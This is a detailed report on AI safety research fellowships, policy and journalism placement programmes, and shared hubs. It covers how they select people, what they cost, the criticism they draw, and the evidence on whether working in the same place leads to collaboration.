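A research fellowship gives each newcomer a mentor, a project and a deadline. The mentors usually have full-time jobs elsewhere, so organisers have to find enough of them, relieve them of administrative work and notice when a fellow gets stuck between meetings. MATS has published an unusual amount about how it does this.

### Choosing the mentors

MATS chooses its mentors first and then lets them choose the fellows. Kidd has described mentors, rather than fellows, as the programme's main client. A mentor's interests largely determine what their fellows study. Mentors also decide how selective to be, and in winter 2023–24 one accepted a third of applicants while another accepted fewer than 3%.

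At that time MATS's executives judged prospective mentors themselves, after asking experts they trusted. A year later 87 researchers applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, but MATS had room for about 80. Twelve advisers from non-profits, AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmakers rated the applicants, and the median applicant received four ratings. MATS generally accepted those who averaged at least 7 out of 10, and took some who scored between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research. It also used the ratings to help decide how many fellows each mentor could have.

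Competition to become a mentor has increased since then. In the discussion under *AI Safety Undervalues Founders*, Kidd said that MATS had accepted every prospective mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. In January 2026 he told The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that the selection committee now had between 20 and 40 members. According to a MATS job advert, *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026), the process for returning mentors also considers fellows' ratings, how engaged the mentor was, and what earlier fellows went on to publish and do. The person hired will propose how to divide roughly 300 places a year among mentors and research agendas.

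MATS calls its selection process a "chain of trust", in which staff choose advisers, advisers choose mentors and mentors choose fellows. Staff don't need to be experts in every branch of the field, but a poor choice of advisers affects the choice of both mentors and fellows. MATS at first described its advisers only by field and type of employer. One reader objected that outsiders couldn't judge the process without names, and MATS later published some names.

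Another critic complained that MATS had dropped the mentors who worked on the real problems of alignment. Kidd replied that this referred to two people, one of whom had seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a research fellow, and that the committee and past fellows had informed the decision. The critic admitted not knowing the details and called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation they had come across, but still didn't accept deference to a committee as an excuse. This objection seems fair, because a committee of established researchers can tell whether a proposal is competent more easily than whether its whole approach is mistaken. MATS's picks for diversity only partly make up for this.

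### From matching to the final presentation

For autumn 2026, applicants ranked the streams they wanted and wrote answers or proposals for each. MATS then considered both applicants' and mentors' preferences, according to Opportunities for Youth's *MATS Research Fellowship 2026* (2026). Some mentors prefer to select people through a trial. In winter 2023–24, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda gave 30 people about a month of remote training, which ended with a research sprint in pairs, and kept ten. The trial demanded a lot from the other 20, though MATS thought the training was probably still worth their time. A trial also lets a mentor see how well people do the actual work, which application forms predict poorly.

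*The serious people are in War Mode* is by a fellow who attended MATS from January to March 2026, in a stream led by Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Alex Cloud of Anthropic. As far as the fellow could tell, most teams considered one or two projects for up to two weeks before starting work. The fellow's own team spent about five of the twelve weeks running small experiments to find an idea worth pursuing. That left about seven weeks for the project, which is tight, but a fellow who commits to a bad idea in the first week may waste the whole fellowship.

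The main event of the team's week was a Thursday morning meeting with the mentors. The fellow and a teammate had just under an hour to present the past week's experiments, discuss them and plan the next ones. Sometimes they learned that a full day's work could never have succeeded. Between meetings, the mentors answered questions on Slack when they had a free moment, so the fellow recommends replying to them at once. Mentors' time was similarly limited in winter 2023–24, when the median fellow reported two hours of communication a week with their mentor.

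According to the same account, most fellows worked 10 to 12 hours on weekdays, plus a few hours at weekends. The writer found this surprisingly sustainable because MATS took care of food, housing and most errands. One reader doubted that anyone could work like this for years, and worried that people who did might stop asking whether their project was worth doing.

In winter 2023–24, MATS fellows submitted a written research plan halfway through the programme. It had to explain which danger from AI their work addressed, how the research would reduce that danger, and what they would do next. Ten alumni graded the plans, and many fellows reused the text in grant applications. A plan can't remove the pressure to produce something visible, though. One current mentor wrote in a comment on Kidd's post that fellows' careers benefit most from projects outsiders can easily recognise, even when mentors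 would rather they spent the time thinking. For a recent cohort, this mentor picked people who seemed happy to spend three months thinking.

Seminars matter less than their prominence in brochures suggests. MATS held 12 with guest speakers that winter. Fellows who filled in the feedback forms rated them 6.8 out of 10 on average, and the median fellow called them a small part of the programme's value. Weekly discussions of AI strategy were less popular. More than half of fellows wanted fewer of them, and MATS decided to make them optional. One fellow complained that they took half a day, including the reading, just as deadlines approached.

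Informal contact seems to help fellows more. Over the ten weeks, the median fellow gained five people they could ask for professional advice and five possible collaborators. Remote fellows gained fewer. The 2026 fellow says they avoided two dead ends because other fellows mentioned over dinner that someone was already pursuing the same ideas. None of this was online, so a newcomer working alone could not have found it out.

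The winter 2023–24 programme ended with a two-day symposium, where each fellow gave a ten-minute talk to peers and local researchers, who graded it. Many fellows then continued into the extension, and Kidd puts the share who continue at about 75%. In early 2024 MATS admitted 36 of 50 applicants to it, based on mentors' endorsements, grades for their research plans, and whether they had secured funding elsewhere. MATS now advertises the extension as fully funded, so fellows don't have to apply for a grant, but they also lose an outside opinion on their work.

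The 2026 fellow advises newcomers to leave job applications until the extension, because a good reference from a mentor is worth more than time spent on interviews. The fellow also suspects that MATS designed the extension so that people with rent to pay don't have to take the first well-paid job making AI more capable. According to MATS's *Extension Program Manager*, another job advert, fellows go on from the extension to academic posts, independent research funding or new organisations, among other things.

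### What research managers do

MATS pairs each fellow with a research manager as well as a mentor. *About my Job* is one research manager's account of doing this work in London in 2025. The manager met each fellow for about half an hour a week and spent roughly another hour on follow-up. They discussed progress and wellbeing, planned experiments, set goals and prepared questions for the mentor. The manager also commented on drafts, helped with job and grant applications and dealt with practical problems such as access to computing. The manager thinks deep technical knowledge is often unnecessary, but warns that a research manager who only encourages can let a fellow waste weeks on uninformative experiments.

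The job grew out of voluntary coaching sessions. Two fellows with the same mentor might see different coaches, who rarely spoke to the mentor, so nobody noticed when both had the same problem. In autumn 2023 MATS tried compulsory weekly check-ins with all the fellows mentored by Ethan Perez, and sent him a summary each week. Perez said the summaries gave him nearly all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins, and MATS adopted the system more widely that winter.

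This arrangement makes the manager answerable to both the fellow and the mentor. *About my Job* describes the manager's core duty as being to the fellow, and describes removing anything sensitive from the notes before the mentor sees them. Fellows need that protection because the mentor's opinion affects their extension and reference. But some mentors value the reports because they reveal things the fellow hasn't told them. A programme that copies the role should tell fellows on the first day what it will pass on to mentors.

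MATS asked scholars and mentors about research managers after its winter 2023–24 programme. The results are nearly three years old but are still the most detailed of their kind. Judging from the published totals, about 15 mentors answered.

| Winter 2023–24 | Fellows (56) | Mentors (about 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of recommending research management, out of 10 | 7.9 | 7.7 |
| Extra work accomplished, median estimate | 10% | 10% |
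| Extra productive hours over ten weeks, median | 10 | 4 |
| Grant they would have accepted instead, median | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Grant they would have accepted instead, average | $1,711 | $5,900 |

People aren't good at estimating how much they would have achieved without help, so the percentages deserve little weight. The answers about alternatives are more persuasive. Every mentor who answered thought they could have provided some of the same support, but 57% said they probably wouldn't have spent the time. Only 7% of fellows thought their mentor would have done it better. Of the mentors who had a research manager, 40% thought the manager would benefit from more research experience, which suggests that *About my Job* understates how much technical knowledge matters.

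Of the 61 fellows who answered, 38% called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS, and half of the rest chose their peers. Mentors enjoyed helping new researchers and gaining experience as supervisors, and rated their likelihood of recommending MATS at 8.2 out of 10. Mentoring also took time, and 95% of mentors said that another fellow would have slowed their own projects.

Newer evidence is less detailed. Kidd reported in late 2025 that participants rated the latest programme 9.4 out of 10 on average. In winter 2023–24, participants rated their likelihood of recommending the programme at 9.2 on average. Organisers can learn little from further increases in scores this close to the maximum. The 2026 fellow found research managers "very surprisingly helpful" and compared them to life coaches who specialise in research.

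### What a fellowship costs

For summer 2026, MATS advertised a stipend of $15,000 and a computing budget of $12,000 for each of 120 fellows, or $3.24 million in all. It then doubled the computing budget. The autumn programme lasted ten weeks instead of twelve and offered a stipend of $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month. To make the terms comparable, the table is based on four-week months and an assumed 120 fellows throughout.

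| | Summer 2026, as advertised | Summer 2026, with more computing | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stipend per fellow | $15,000 | $15,000 | $12,500 |
| Computing per fellow | $12,000 | $24,000 | $20,000 |
| Both, per fellow | $27,000 | $39,000 | $32,500 |
| Both, for 120 fellows | $3.24M | $4.68M | $3.90M |

Fellows have to justify what they spend on computing, and Kidd said in January 2026 that most came nowhere near the $12,000 limit. A few need far more. The 2026 fellow and a teammate asked for $3,000 beyond their allowance, and some fellows who trained models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, used over $40,000 each in three months. A smaller programme would do better to pool its computing money than to divide it equally.

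Housing, travel, meals, offices and staff are additional costs. In early 2026 fellows could spend $25 on each lunch and dinner, which comes to $3,000 per person over twelve five-day weeks, or $360,000 for 120 people.

Research managers usually seem to support around ten fellows each. GovAI's *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)* gives a range of 10 to 15 for an institute that specialises in AI governance. At MATS, a senior manager leads three or four others, and each team supports roughly 20 to 64 fellows (*Senior Research Manager*). *Research Manager, AI Governance* advertises a London post covering 8 to 14 fellows, with a full-time salary of £58,500 to £70,000 a year. Twelve weeks of that salary cost about £1,000 to £2,000 per fellow, excluding employer's taxes and preparation time. In the winter 2023–24 survey, fellows and mentors together valued research management at around $3,100 per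 fellow, so it probably justifies its cost, but not by much.

The closest figure to a full cost comes from Kidd, who wrote in late 2025 that each additional fellow costs $40,800. At that rate, 120 fellows would cost $4.9 million. The $40,800 is the cost of adding one person to a programme that already has its core staff and systems, so a new programme would probably cost more per fellow. Kidd also gave the figure before MATS doubled the computing budget. It may exclude stipends, which a third party pays. If so, the full cost would have been $55,800 per fellow.

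Extensions can cost more than the programme itself. If 90 of 120 fellows stayed for six months at $5,000 a month, their stipends alone would total $2.7 million, compared with $1.8 million for all 120 fellows' stipends over the summer.

MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for winter 2023–24 after surveying alumni, who said they would have taken part for $2,160 a month on average. More than a third said they would have taken part unpaid. The saving paid for about 18 more fellows. MATS acknowledged that a survey of alumni misses people who never applied because they couldn't afford to, and it had heard of one such person. The stipend is now $5,000 a month, only slightly more than the $4,800 it paid after the cut.

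### Remote programmes and smaller cohorts

SPAR, which Kairos runs, avoids most of these costs. It is remote and part-time, so participants can find out whether they like research without leaving a job or a degree, and nobody needs a visa. It paid no stipend when Kidd compared it with MATS in late 2025, and it took about 300 people in one round that year. In *Kairos has raised $50M to build talent infrastructure for AI safety*, Kairos reported 6,000 applications for the latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500. In January 2026 it had only three employees, who also supported university groups.

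SPAR participants also get less help than MATS fellows. Kairos now wants to spend more on costs such as computing, and plans to hire research managers to support less experienced mentors, which would bring SPAR closer to MATS. Kidd would bet that the average SPAR participant has much less impact through research than the average MATS fellow, though he notes that other differences between the programmes could explain a gap. Even if he is right, SPAR could be the better use of money, because an extra participant costs so little.

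AI Safety Camp's project teams are a way around the shortage of mentors. In the comments on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, someone who attended in spring 2022 wrote that MATS could not have replaced the camp for them, and that they understood the camp to be designed to work without established mentors. This is an advantage, but a team of beginners may have nobody to tell them that an experiment will fail, as the mentors on Turner and Cloud's team regularly did. The camp survived the funding crisis that prompted the post, though another commenter thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason for turning it down.

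ERA and Pivotal bring small cohorts together in Britain. In 2023 ERA hosted 24 researchers in Cambridge for eight weeks to work on nuclear war, pandemics and climate change as well as AI. The programme opened with a two-day workshop at which speakers openly disagreed about basic questions, and it included 34 speaker events in all. Fellows rated the knowledge they gained 8.4 out of 10 but the research skills they gained only 7.1, probably because a mathematical project and a study of treaties need different methods. Many said contact with other fellows was one of the most important parts of the programme. These results are old, and the cohort was so small that a couple of unhappy fellows could noticeably shift an average.

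ERA's difficulties were mostly practical. It announced events at short notice, and one fellow rated them 9 for quality and 2 for organisation. The organisers had planned to focus on outside contacts towards the end of the fellowship, but by then fellows wanted to finish their research and many potential contacts were on holiday. Introductions are probably more useful in the first few weeks, when fellows can still change their projects in response.

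Pivotal runs for nine weeks in London. Most of its fellows finish a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages, and about 70% of recent fellows have gone on to funded extensions of up to six months. For its seventh cohort it offered a stipend of £6,000 to £8,000, £2,000 for accommodation and at least £2,500 for computing. That comes to at least £10,500 to £12,500 per fellow, depending on the stipend, before travel, meals and desks. Fellows work at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a hub where many MATS fellows have also spent their extensions, so a small programme can offer many contacts without building its own network. Its mentors come from Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and other organisations that also supply mentors to MATS. New fellowships on this model are fairly cheap to start, but they compete for the same supervisors.

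## Placing fellows in government and newsrooms

Research fellows usually work under someone who already works in AI safety. Placement fellowships instead send people to a senator's office, a federal agency, a think tank or a newspaper. A donor-funded organisation selects the fellows, trains them for a few months and pays them, while the host decides whom to take and what work to give them. The host gets someone who understands AI at little or no cost, and the fellow gets into a profession that can be hard to enter. But this means donors with strong views on AI are paying some of the people who help to write laws and news about it, and critics with very different politics have objected to this since 2023.

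### From Open Philanthropy's fellowship to Horizon

The main example in Washington is the Horizon Fellowship, run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot described its origins in an interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). In 2019 he was helping to hire staff for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank. Engineers who understood AI had no policy experience and were risky to hire, so it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He knew of few programmes that could help the engineers. Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, agreed to incubate one because he had no nonprofit of his own.

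In January 2022, Open Philanthropy committed $2,869,940 to the first class, under the name Technology Policy Fellowship. That is about $191,000 for each of the 15 fellows, including running costs and grants to some of the hosts. Ten fellows went to think tanks, three to executive agencies and two to Congress. A third of the class worked on biosecurity rather than AI. According to Open Philanthropy's profiles, three of the 15 had worked at research centres concerned with existential or long-term risk. But Michael Yang had studied algorithmic fairness, and Max Katz, an astrophysicist, came from the chipmaker Nvidia to the office of Senator Martin Heinrich.

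Horizon then became a separate organisation and took over the programme. The second cohort had 20 fellows, according to the EA Forum post *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advert *Senior Program Associate* gives a total of more than 80 fellows since 2022, with another 35 in 2026. The table compares Horizon's current terms (Binghamton University, *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, 2026) with those of the main journalism programme (Tarbell Center, *Fellowship*).

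| | Horizon, 2027 cohort | Tarbell, 2027–28 cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Training | January to March, part-time and remote, then a weekend in Washington | June to August, full-time and remote, then a week in person |
| Placement | 6 months for junior fellows, 12 for others, who may get a second term | 9 months, with a possible extra year |
| Salary | $78,000 junior, $130,000 standard, $190,000 or more senior | $75,000–$120,000 standard, $115,000–$135,000 senior |
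| Past hosts | Commerce and State Departments, Senate Commerce Committee, Carnegie Endowment | CBS News, TIME, MIT Technology Review, Bureau of Investigative Journalism |
| Who directs the work | The host organisation | The host newsroom |

Applicants to Horizon answer written questions, give references, attend interviews and do a short paid work test. Fellows can hold a job during the training. They then decide which hosts to approach, and Horizon helps with introductions and interview practice. Most fellows receive several offers. Junior fellows can go only to think tanks, not to Congress or the agencies.

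The standard salary was $105,000 in 2023. Zwetsloot said then that paying too much would attract people who wouldn't later accept a government salary. Horizon has since raised the standard salary by nearly a quarter and added the senior level, for people with about 12 years' experience. With the stipends for benefits and professional development, a mid-level fellow now costs $150,000 a year, before spending on training and staff.

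Horizon has a written fundraising policy meant to keep donors from influencing its work. It refuses money from anyone who appears to want the fellowship to produce specific policy outcomes. It also says that it takes no policy positions and lets fellows and hosts set their own agenda. These rules would stop a company from sponsoring a fellow to work on a particular bill, but they can't do much about a donor who has a fairly clear idea of what better laws would be and expects that more people with AI expertise in government will lead to them.

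The rule that the host directs the work is also weaker at some hosts than at others. A senator has their own voters and priorities, but CSET, which hosted one of the first 15 fellows, got most of its money from the same foundation that funded the fellowship.

In Europe, the Talos Fellowship similarly prepares people for careers in AI policy by training them and then placing them at policy organisations such as think tanks.

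### Tarbell's version for newsrooms

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism screens candidates with a work test and an interview. Newsrooms then interview those who pass and can reject any of them. The fellowship's course covers AI and journalism and includes graded assignments. Tarbell rarely sponsors visas, so most fellows already have the right to work where the newsroom is.

The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. An earlier announcement, *Tarbell Fellowship 2025*, offered at most $50,000 for the nine-month placement. Today's lowest salary is higher, but it may also cover the training.

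Tarbell says that neither it nor its donors control what fellows write, and that it doesn't select for ideology. Its profile on the jobs site Idealist, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, describes its purpose as fact-based reporting from diverse perspectives. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, its post on the EA Forum, makes a slightly different case to effective altruists, saying that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals" and hold AI companies accountable. Most editors would approve of holding companies accountable. Driving engagement with policy proposals is closer to how an advocacy group would describe its own work, though engagement can include criticism.

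Manifund's grants database, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, records about $26 million from 11 funders since 2022, with 89% from Coefficient Giving and 8% from Jaan Tallinn. The small donors include Ryan Kidd of MATS, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research recommended a grant of $10,000. Hobbhahn said that several Tarbell fellows had read the research before interviewing him and that their articles contained far fewer factual errors than he was used to, though he didn't mean that they shared his opinions. He is well placed to judge their accuracy, but he was also recommending money for reporters who use him as a source, which their readers would want to know.

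### The critics and the replies

Politico published the first prominent criticism of these placements in October 2023. It found that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023). Three of them worked for Senators Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's work on AI with Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader. A fourth had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal. Politico wrote that the fellows had close ties to a network "pushing Washington to focus on the technology's long-term risks". The network's critics feared that this focus would distract Congress from more immediate rules to restrain AI companies. Open Philanthropy had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, which made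 their concern easier to believe.

Open Philanthropy had published the names and hosts of the first class of fellows on its own website, so Lazzaro's description of the influence as covert is hard to accept. However, a lobbyist or voter meeting a Senate aide might not know to look there.

In a statement to Politico, which the Daily Caller News Foundation repeated, Open Philanthropy replied that it "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows". Horizon's founders had worked as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they could set up their own organisation. Zwetsloot says that he ran the project independently from the start. Both accounts may be true of the daily work, but in 2022 the fellowship carried Open Philanthropy's name, and the foundation made grants directly to the fellows. Zwetsloot answered the charge that former employees of AI companies would favour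 those companies by saying that some are quite critical because of what they saw there.

By November 2025 the complaint had almost reversed. In *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, the Washington Examiner objected that Horizon's fellows worked on policies that effective altruists favour, especially limits on selling advanced chips to China. One fellow had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Another had researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which is less surprising because that agency administers them.

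One of the newspaper's examples was Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow and introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The bill would give American buyers priority for top chips. His office didn't respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape it. Many national security hawks want such controls for their own reasons, so Banks may not have needed persuading. Even so, a fellow who knew the subject could have sped up the drafting, and the bill's opponents would reasonably count that as influence.

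Horizon replied that its fellows and donors span the ideological spectrum and that hosts entirely direct the work. The Washington Examiner's reporting partly supports this. The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and mentioned fellows who had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still objected to the arrangement because he considers it a conflict of interest for a fellow to work on policies in which the funder has an interest, whatever the fellow believes.

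The Washington Examiner's piece on Tarbell, *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, said donors were paying to insert reporters who then amplified the donors' worries. Its review of articles by the 2025 fellows found AI safety and regulation among the most frequent topics. But its examples included deepfakes, cheating, bigoted chatbots and data centres' energy use. Most researchers would class these present-day harms as AI ethics, and they are hardly the main concern of people worried about extinction. The review also did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters at the same newsrooms, who may well have covered much the same topics.

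A Tarbell fellow at NBC News had a clear conflict of interest when reporting accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence critics, because one of those critics, the Future of Life Institute, helps fund Tarbell. NBC disclosed the connection in the article. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, told the newspaper that fellows and newsrooms have complete autonomy.

According to the piece, NBC News announced large layoffs a month after taking on its fellow, whose salary it didn't have to pay. When newsrooms are cutting other reporters, donors can increase the amount of AI coverage by paying for fellows, without changing anything the fellows write.

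The broadest attack came in September 2026 from Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against online censorship. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) described "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts" who want to oversee AI. According to the group, safety organisations publicise alarming incidents, philanthropists subsidise journalists to cover them, and the resulting fear gives evaluators and regulators more power. The group compared this to the earlier growth of organisations that fought disinformation on social media.

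One of its main examples is Aviv Ovadya, who in 2021 proposed ways for Facebook to restrict Donald Trump's account without banning him, and in 2023 joined a committee advising an OpenAI grant programme. His career may show that some people moved from social media policy into AI policy, but it isn't evidence of what happens between a Tarbell fellow and an editor. The group's claim about money is better supported, since Coefficient Giving pays for both safety research and most of Tarbell's budget. But the group treats alarming incidents mainly as a way for experts to gain power, and some of the incidents are real and would get coverage without any subsidy.

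Neither of the Washington Examiner's articles reported a donor ordering, changing or blocking a fellow's work. Donors more obviously influence how many people work on AI and which applicants get the chance. They may also influence fellows who hope for a later job or grant from the same network, although such pressure would be hard to detect from outside. A fairer test than counting topics would compare each fellow's articles with those of colleagues on the same beat, or bills from offices that hosted fellows with bills from similar offices that didn't.

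### Older placement schemes

Congress relied on outside money for expertise long before Horizon existed. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to work there since the 1970s. In October 2023 it added six AI fellows, who worked as a team for senators including Schumer until August 2024. According to The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*, which summarised another Politico story, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money. The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising OpenAI, though he said he had acted on his own. AAAS said the companies had no say in hiring or placement, much as Horizon says of its donors. Stretton made the same objection to both programmes.

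It isn't unusual for an outside organisation to pay a Senate aide, or for the funder to care about the subject. The companies that funded the AAAS team arguably had a more direct financial interest in the outcome than Open Philanthropy did. It was more unusual that Horizon initially depended on one funder, and that this funder also supported several of the places where a fellow might work next. Horizon has since found other donors, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund.

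Some older programmes have stricter rules about fellows' own interests. Health Policy Fellows, which also places people in Congress and the executive branch, requires fellows to step back from board positions before they interview with hosts and to stop outside research once orientation ends. An AI programme could add a rule against fellows taking grants from the programme's donors during a placement and for some time afterwards.

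Funders with opinions are common in journalism too. The Pulitzer Center is supporting nine journalists for ten months with up to $25,000 each, and its *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* criticises technology companies for pushing "extinction narratives". The Center also requires each fellow to plan how the reporting will reach communities and policymakers. *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that OpenAI is the only funder of the latest $10 million for the Lenfest Institute's AI fellowships in local news, half of it in product credits. Editors would have few fellows to choose from if they refused all those whose funders had a view on AI, so disclosure on each relevant story, as at NBC, is more practical.

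### The position in late 2026

The demand for fellows comes partly from Congress's own choices. In the 1990s it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had produced some 750 reports in 23 years and cost $22 million a year at the end. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* quotes Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, who broadly welcomes privately funded fellowships but asks why Congress doesn't hire such people itself. Transformer is a Tarbell project, so it has an interest in how people see these programmes. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, reports that one member, the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, is recruiting an AI fellow directly. The fellow would apparently be the first person on any House member's personal staff to work only on AI.

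Horizon has added an AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which sends experienced people to executive branch offices as quickly as possible. The timing is awkward because in September 2026 the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and one of its under secretaries called the movement's ideology dangerous (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Even fellows with no connection to effective altruism may have to explain who funded their jobs.

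Tarbell is expanding from salaries into grants to newsrooms. It has pledged $10 million by the end of 2027 for mainstream and independent coverage (Tani 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). The first $480,000 goes to *Machine Gods*, a video podcast at the American public broadcaster NPR, and NPR will receive another $250,000 separately (Abu-Fadel 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). These grants may test Tarbell's promise of independence more severely than the fellowship has, because a newsroom can lose one visiting reporter fairly easily, while the people running a programme that depends on a large grant have more reason to worry about renewal.

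## Shared offices, residencies and group houses

Hubs, residencies and group houses can provide a desk and colleagues to people who may have neither, such as someone whose research fellowship has just ended or who lives on a small grant. Fellows who work in a Senate office or a newsroom get both from their host.

Organisers expect several benefits from bringing people together. Researchers hear by chance about unpublished work, as one MATS fellow did over dinner, and find collaborators. Employers and funders can see how someone thinks before offering them anything, which matters in a field that relies heavily on references. A cheap room makes a grant last longer. Someone whose grant has run out may also be slower to leave the field if most of their friends work in the same building.

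### The main hubs and houses

Constellation, in Berkeley, seems to be the busiest hub. According to its job advert for a *Talent Mobilization Program Manager*, it hosts over 200 people a week from dozens of AI safety organisations. It started as a project of Redwood Research and now belongs to an independent nonprofit. Open Philanthropy (2023) recommended a $3 million grant for it when people from about 20 organisations worked there, including some of the funder's own staff. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation — General Support* records another $3.2 million. Grantmakers who work among researchers can get to know them easily, but this favours researchers who already have access to the building.

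Constellation gives ongoing access to "select individuals and teams", and newcomers can also get in through its programmes. One of these, the Visiting Fellowship, is for people who already research AI safety full-time. It lasts three to six months and pays for housing in Berkeley, travel and weekday meals, according to *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*. Fellows don't have to attend anything.

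Lighthaven, Lightcone Infrastructure's venue in Berkeley, resembles a small conference centre with bedrooms. Programmes such as MATS rent it, and it has hosted a bootcamp for online creators. Lightcone charges roughly $100 to $250 per person per day for retreats, conferences and lodging. Projects that the staff particularly like can get large discounts or use the venue for free.

Mox opened in San Francisco in February 2025 and now fills four floors. In early 2026 it had 183 members and 15 private offices, and 50 to 80 people came in on a typical working day. A desk costs $800 a month and a four-person office $3,200. Mox looks for people who think transformative AI is coming, have a clear idea of what a good outcome would be, and are working on a credible project towards it. These criteria admit much work outside AI safety, including that of animal welfare groups and a company building a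 preschool for robots.

The main British example is the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), where Pivotal's fellows work. Mox's organisers say in *An incubator & community space in SF*, a fundraising page, that they believe Mox's costs compare favourably with those of Constellation, Lighthaven and LISA, but they give no figures for the other three.

CEEALAR, the Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research, combines home and workplace in Blackpool, in the north of England. *Grantee Residency*, an AI-written listing, describes a house of 15 to 20 people working on AI safety or other catastrophic risks. They pay between nothing and £900 a month for a room and vegan food. Residents come for six weeks at first and can extend to 12 months. Savings of £5,400 would last six months at the top rate, compared with a little over two months at Lighthaven's lowest standard rate. CEEALAR decides on applications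 within one or two weeks, but residents may then wait up to eight weeks to arrive with a suitable cohort, so applying early would help anyone whose grant is about to end.

Group houses usually have no formal funder or admission rule, and the housemates split the rent and decide who moves in. The houses rarely publish anything, but some of their ties to the field's institutions are public. Joel Becker, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, disclosed on Mox's fundraising page that he lived with Rachel Shu, Mox's director, and Austin Chen, who helps lead Mox and works at Manifund. Becker had planned to give Manifund or Mox between $20,000 and $40,000 of his own money, but decided that this might create too large a conflict of interest and urged others to donate instead.

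| Place | Size | Price to users | Who gets in | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation, Berkeley | Over 200 people a week | Free for visiting fellows, with housing | Selected people and teams | Coefficient Giving |
| Lighthaven, Berkeley | 10–20 permanent users, plus visiting programmes | About $100–$250 a day | Mostly programmes and events | Fees and donations |
| Mox, San Francisco | 183 members | $800 a month per desk | People whose work fits its aims | Fees, grants and individual donors |
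| CEEALAR, Blackpool | 15–20 residents | £0–£900 a month, with food | People working on catastrophic risks | Subsidies and residents' contributions |
| Group house | Varies | A share of the rent | Whoever the housemates choose | The housemates |

### Does closeness produce collaboration?

The best evidence on whether sharing space leads people to work together comes from places where people had little choice about where they sat. Counting joint projects among a hub's members doesn't settle the question, because people who want to work together also choose to sit together.

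In *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, Catalini (2018) used laboratory moves at the Jussieu campus in Paris as a natural experiment. Contractors removed asbestos from the campus buildings between 1997 and 2014, and laboratories had to move, often at short notice and with little say over where they went. The moves brought 383 pairs of laboratories into the same building and separated 248 others. Catalini compared each pair's joint publications before and after the move, using pairs that had not moved together or apart as a control.

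Sharing a building made a pair of laboratories 3.5 times as likely to publish together in a given year. But only 0.4% of all pairs did so in any one year, and the estimated increase was about 1.5 percentage points, so nearly all the new neighbours still published nothing together. The increase took at least two years to appear and came mostly from laboratories that had previously worked on different topics and cited different papers.

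When neighbours had to move apart, their collaboration did not fall significantly. Catalini concludes that closeness mainly helps scientists find each other, and that they can then keep working together from a distance. Matt Clancy, who reviews innovation research in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, takes the same view, partly because of this study. However, the moves didn't make the campus more collaborative overall. Laboratories gained some partners nearby but lost a larger number further away, and their members worked more with each other. Catalini suspects that the new neighbours were worse matches than the ones the laboratories would have picked.

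A much shorter meeting can also help. Catalini cites an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues, who randomly put scientists from one university in the same room for a 90-minute session. Pairs who shared a room were 75% more likely to apply for a grant together.

Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2023), in *Proximate (Co-)Working*, studied a building much more like Mox, where 251 start-ups rented offices on several floors. Managers filled vacant offices from a waiting list, so the companies had little choice of neighbours. A start-up was 2.5 percentage points more likely to adopt web software that another start-up already used if the two were within 20 metres of each other. Beyond that, companies on the same floor had no more influence on each other than companies on different floors. Kitchens and other common areas extended the range to about 30 metres.

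As in Paris, neighbours that were less alike gained the most. Closeness raised adoption by 3.7 points between companies in different markets, but by only about 1.4 points between companies in similar ones. The building also held a Friday lunch for about 250 people. Dissimilar companies were less likely to attend the same lunches, but they learned more from each other when they did.

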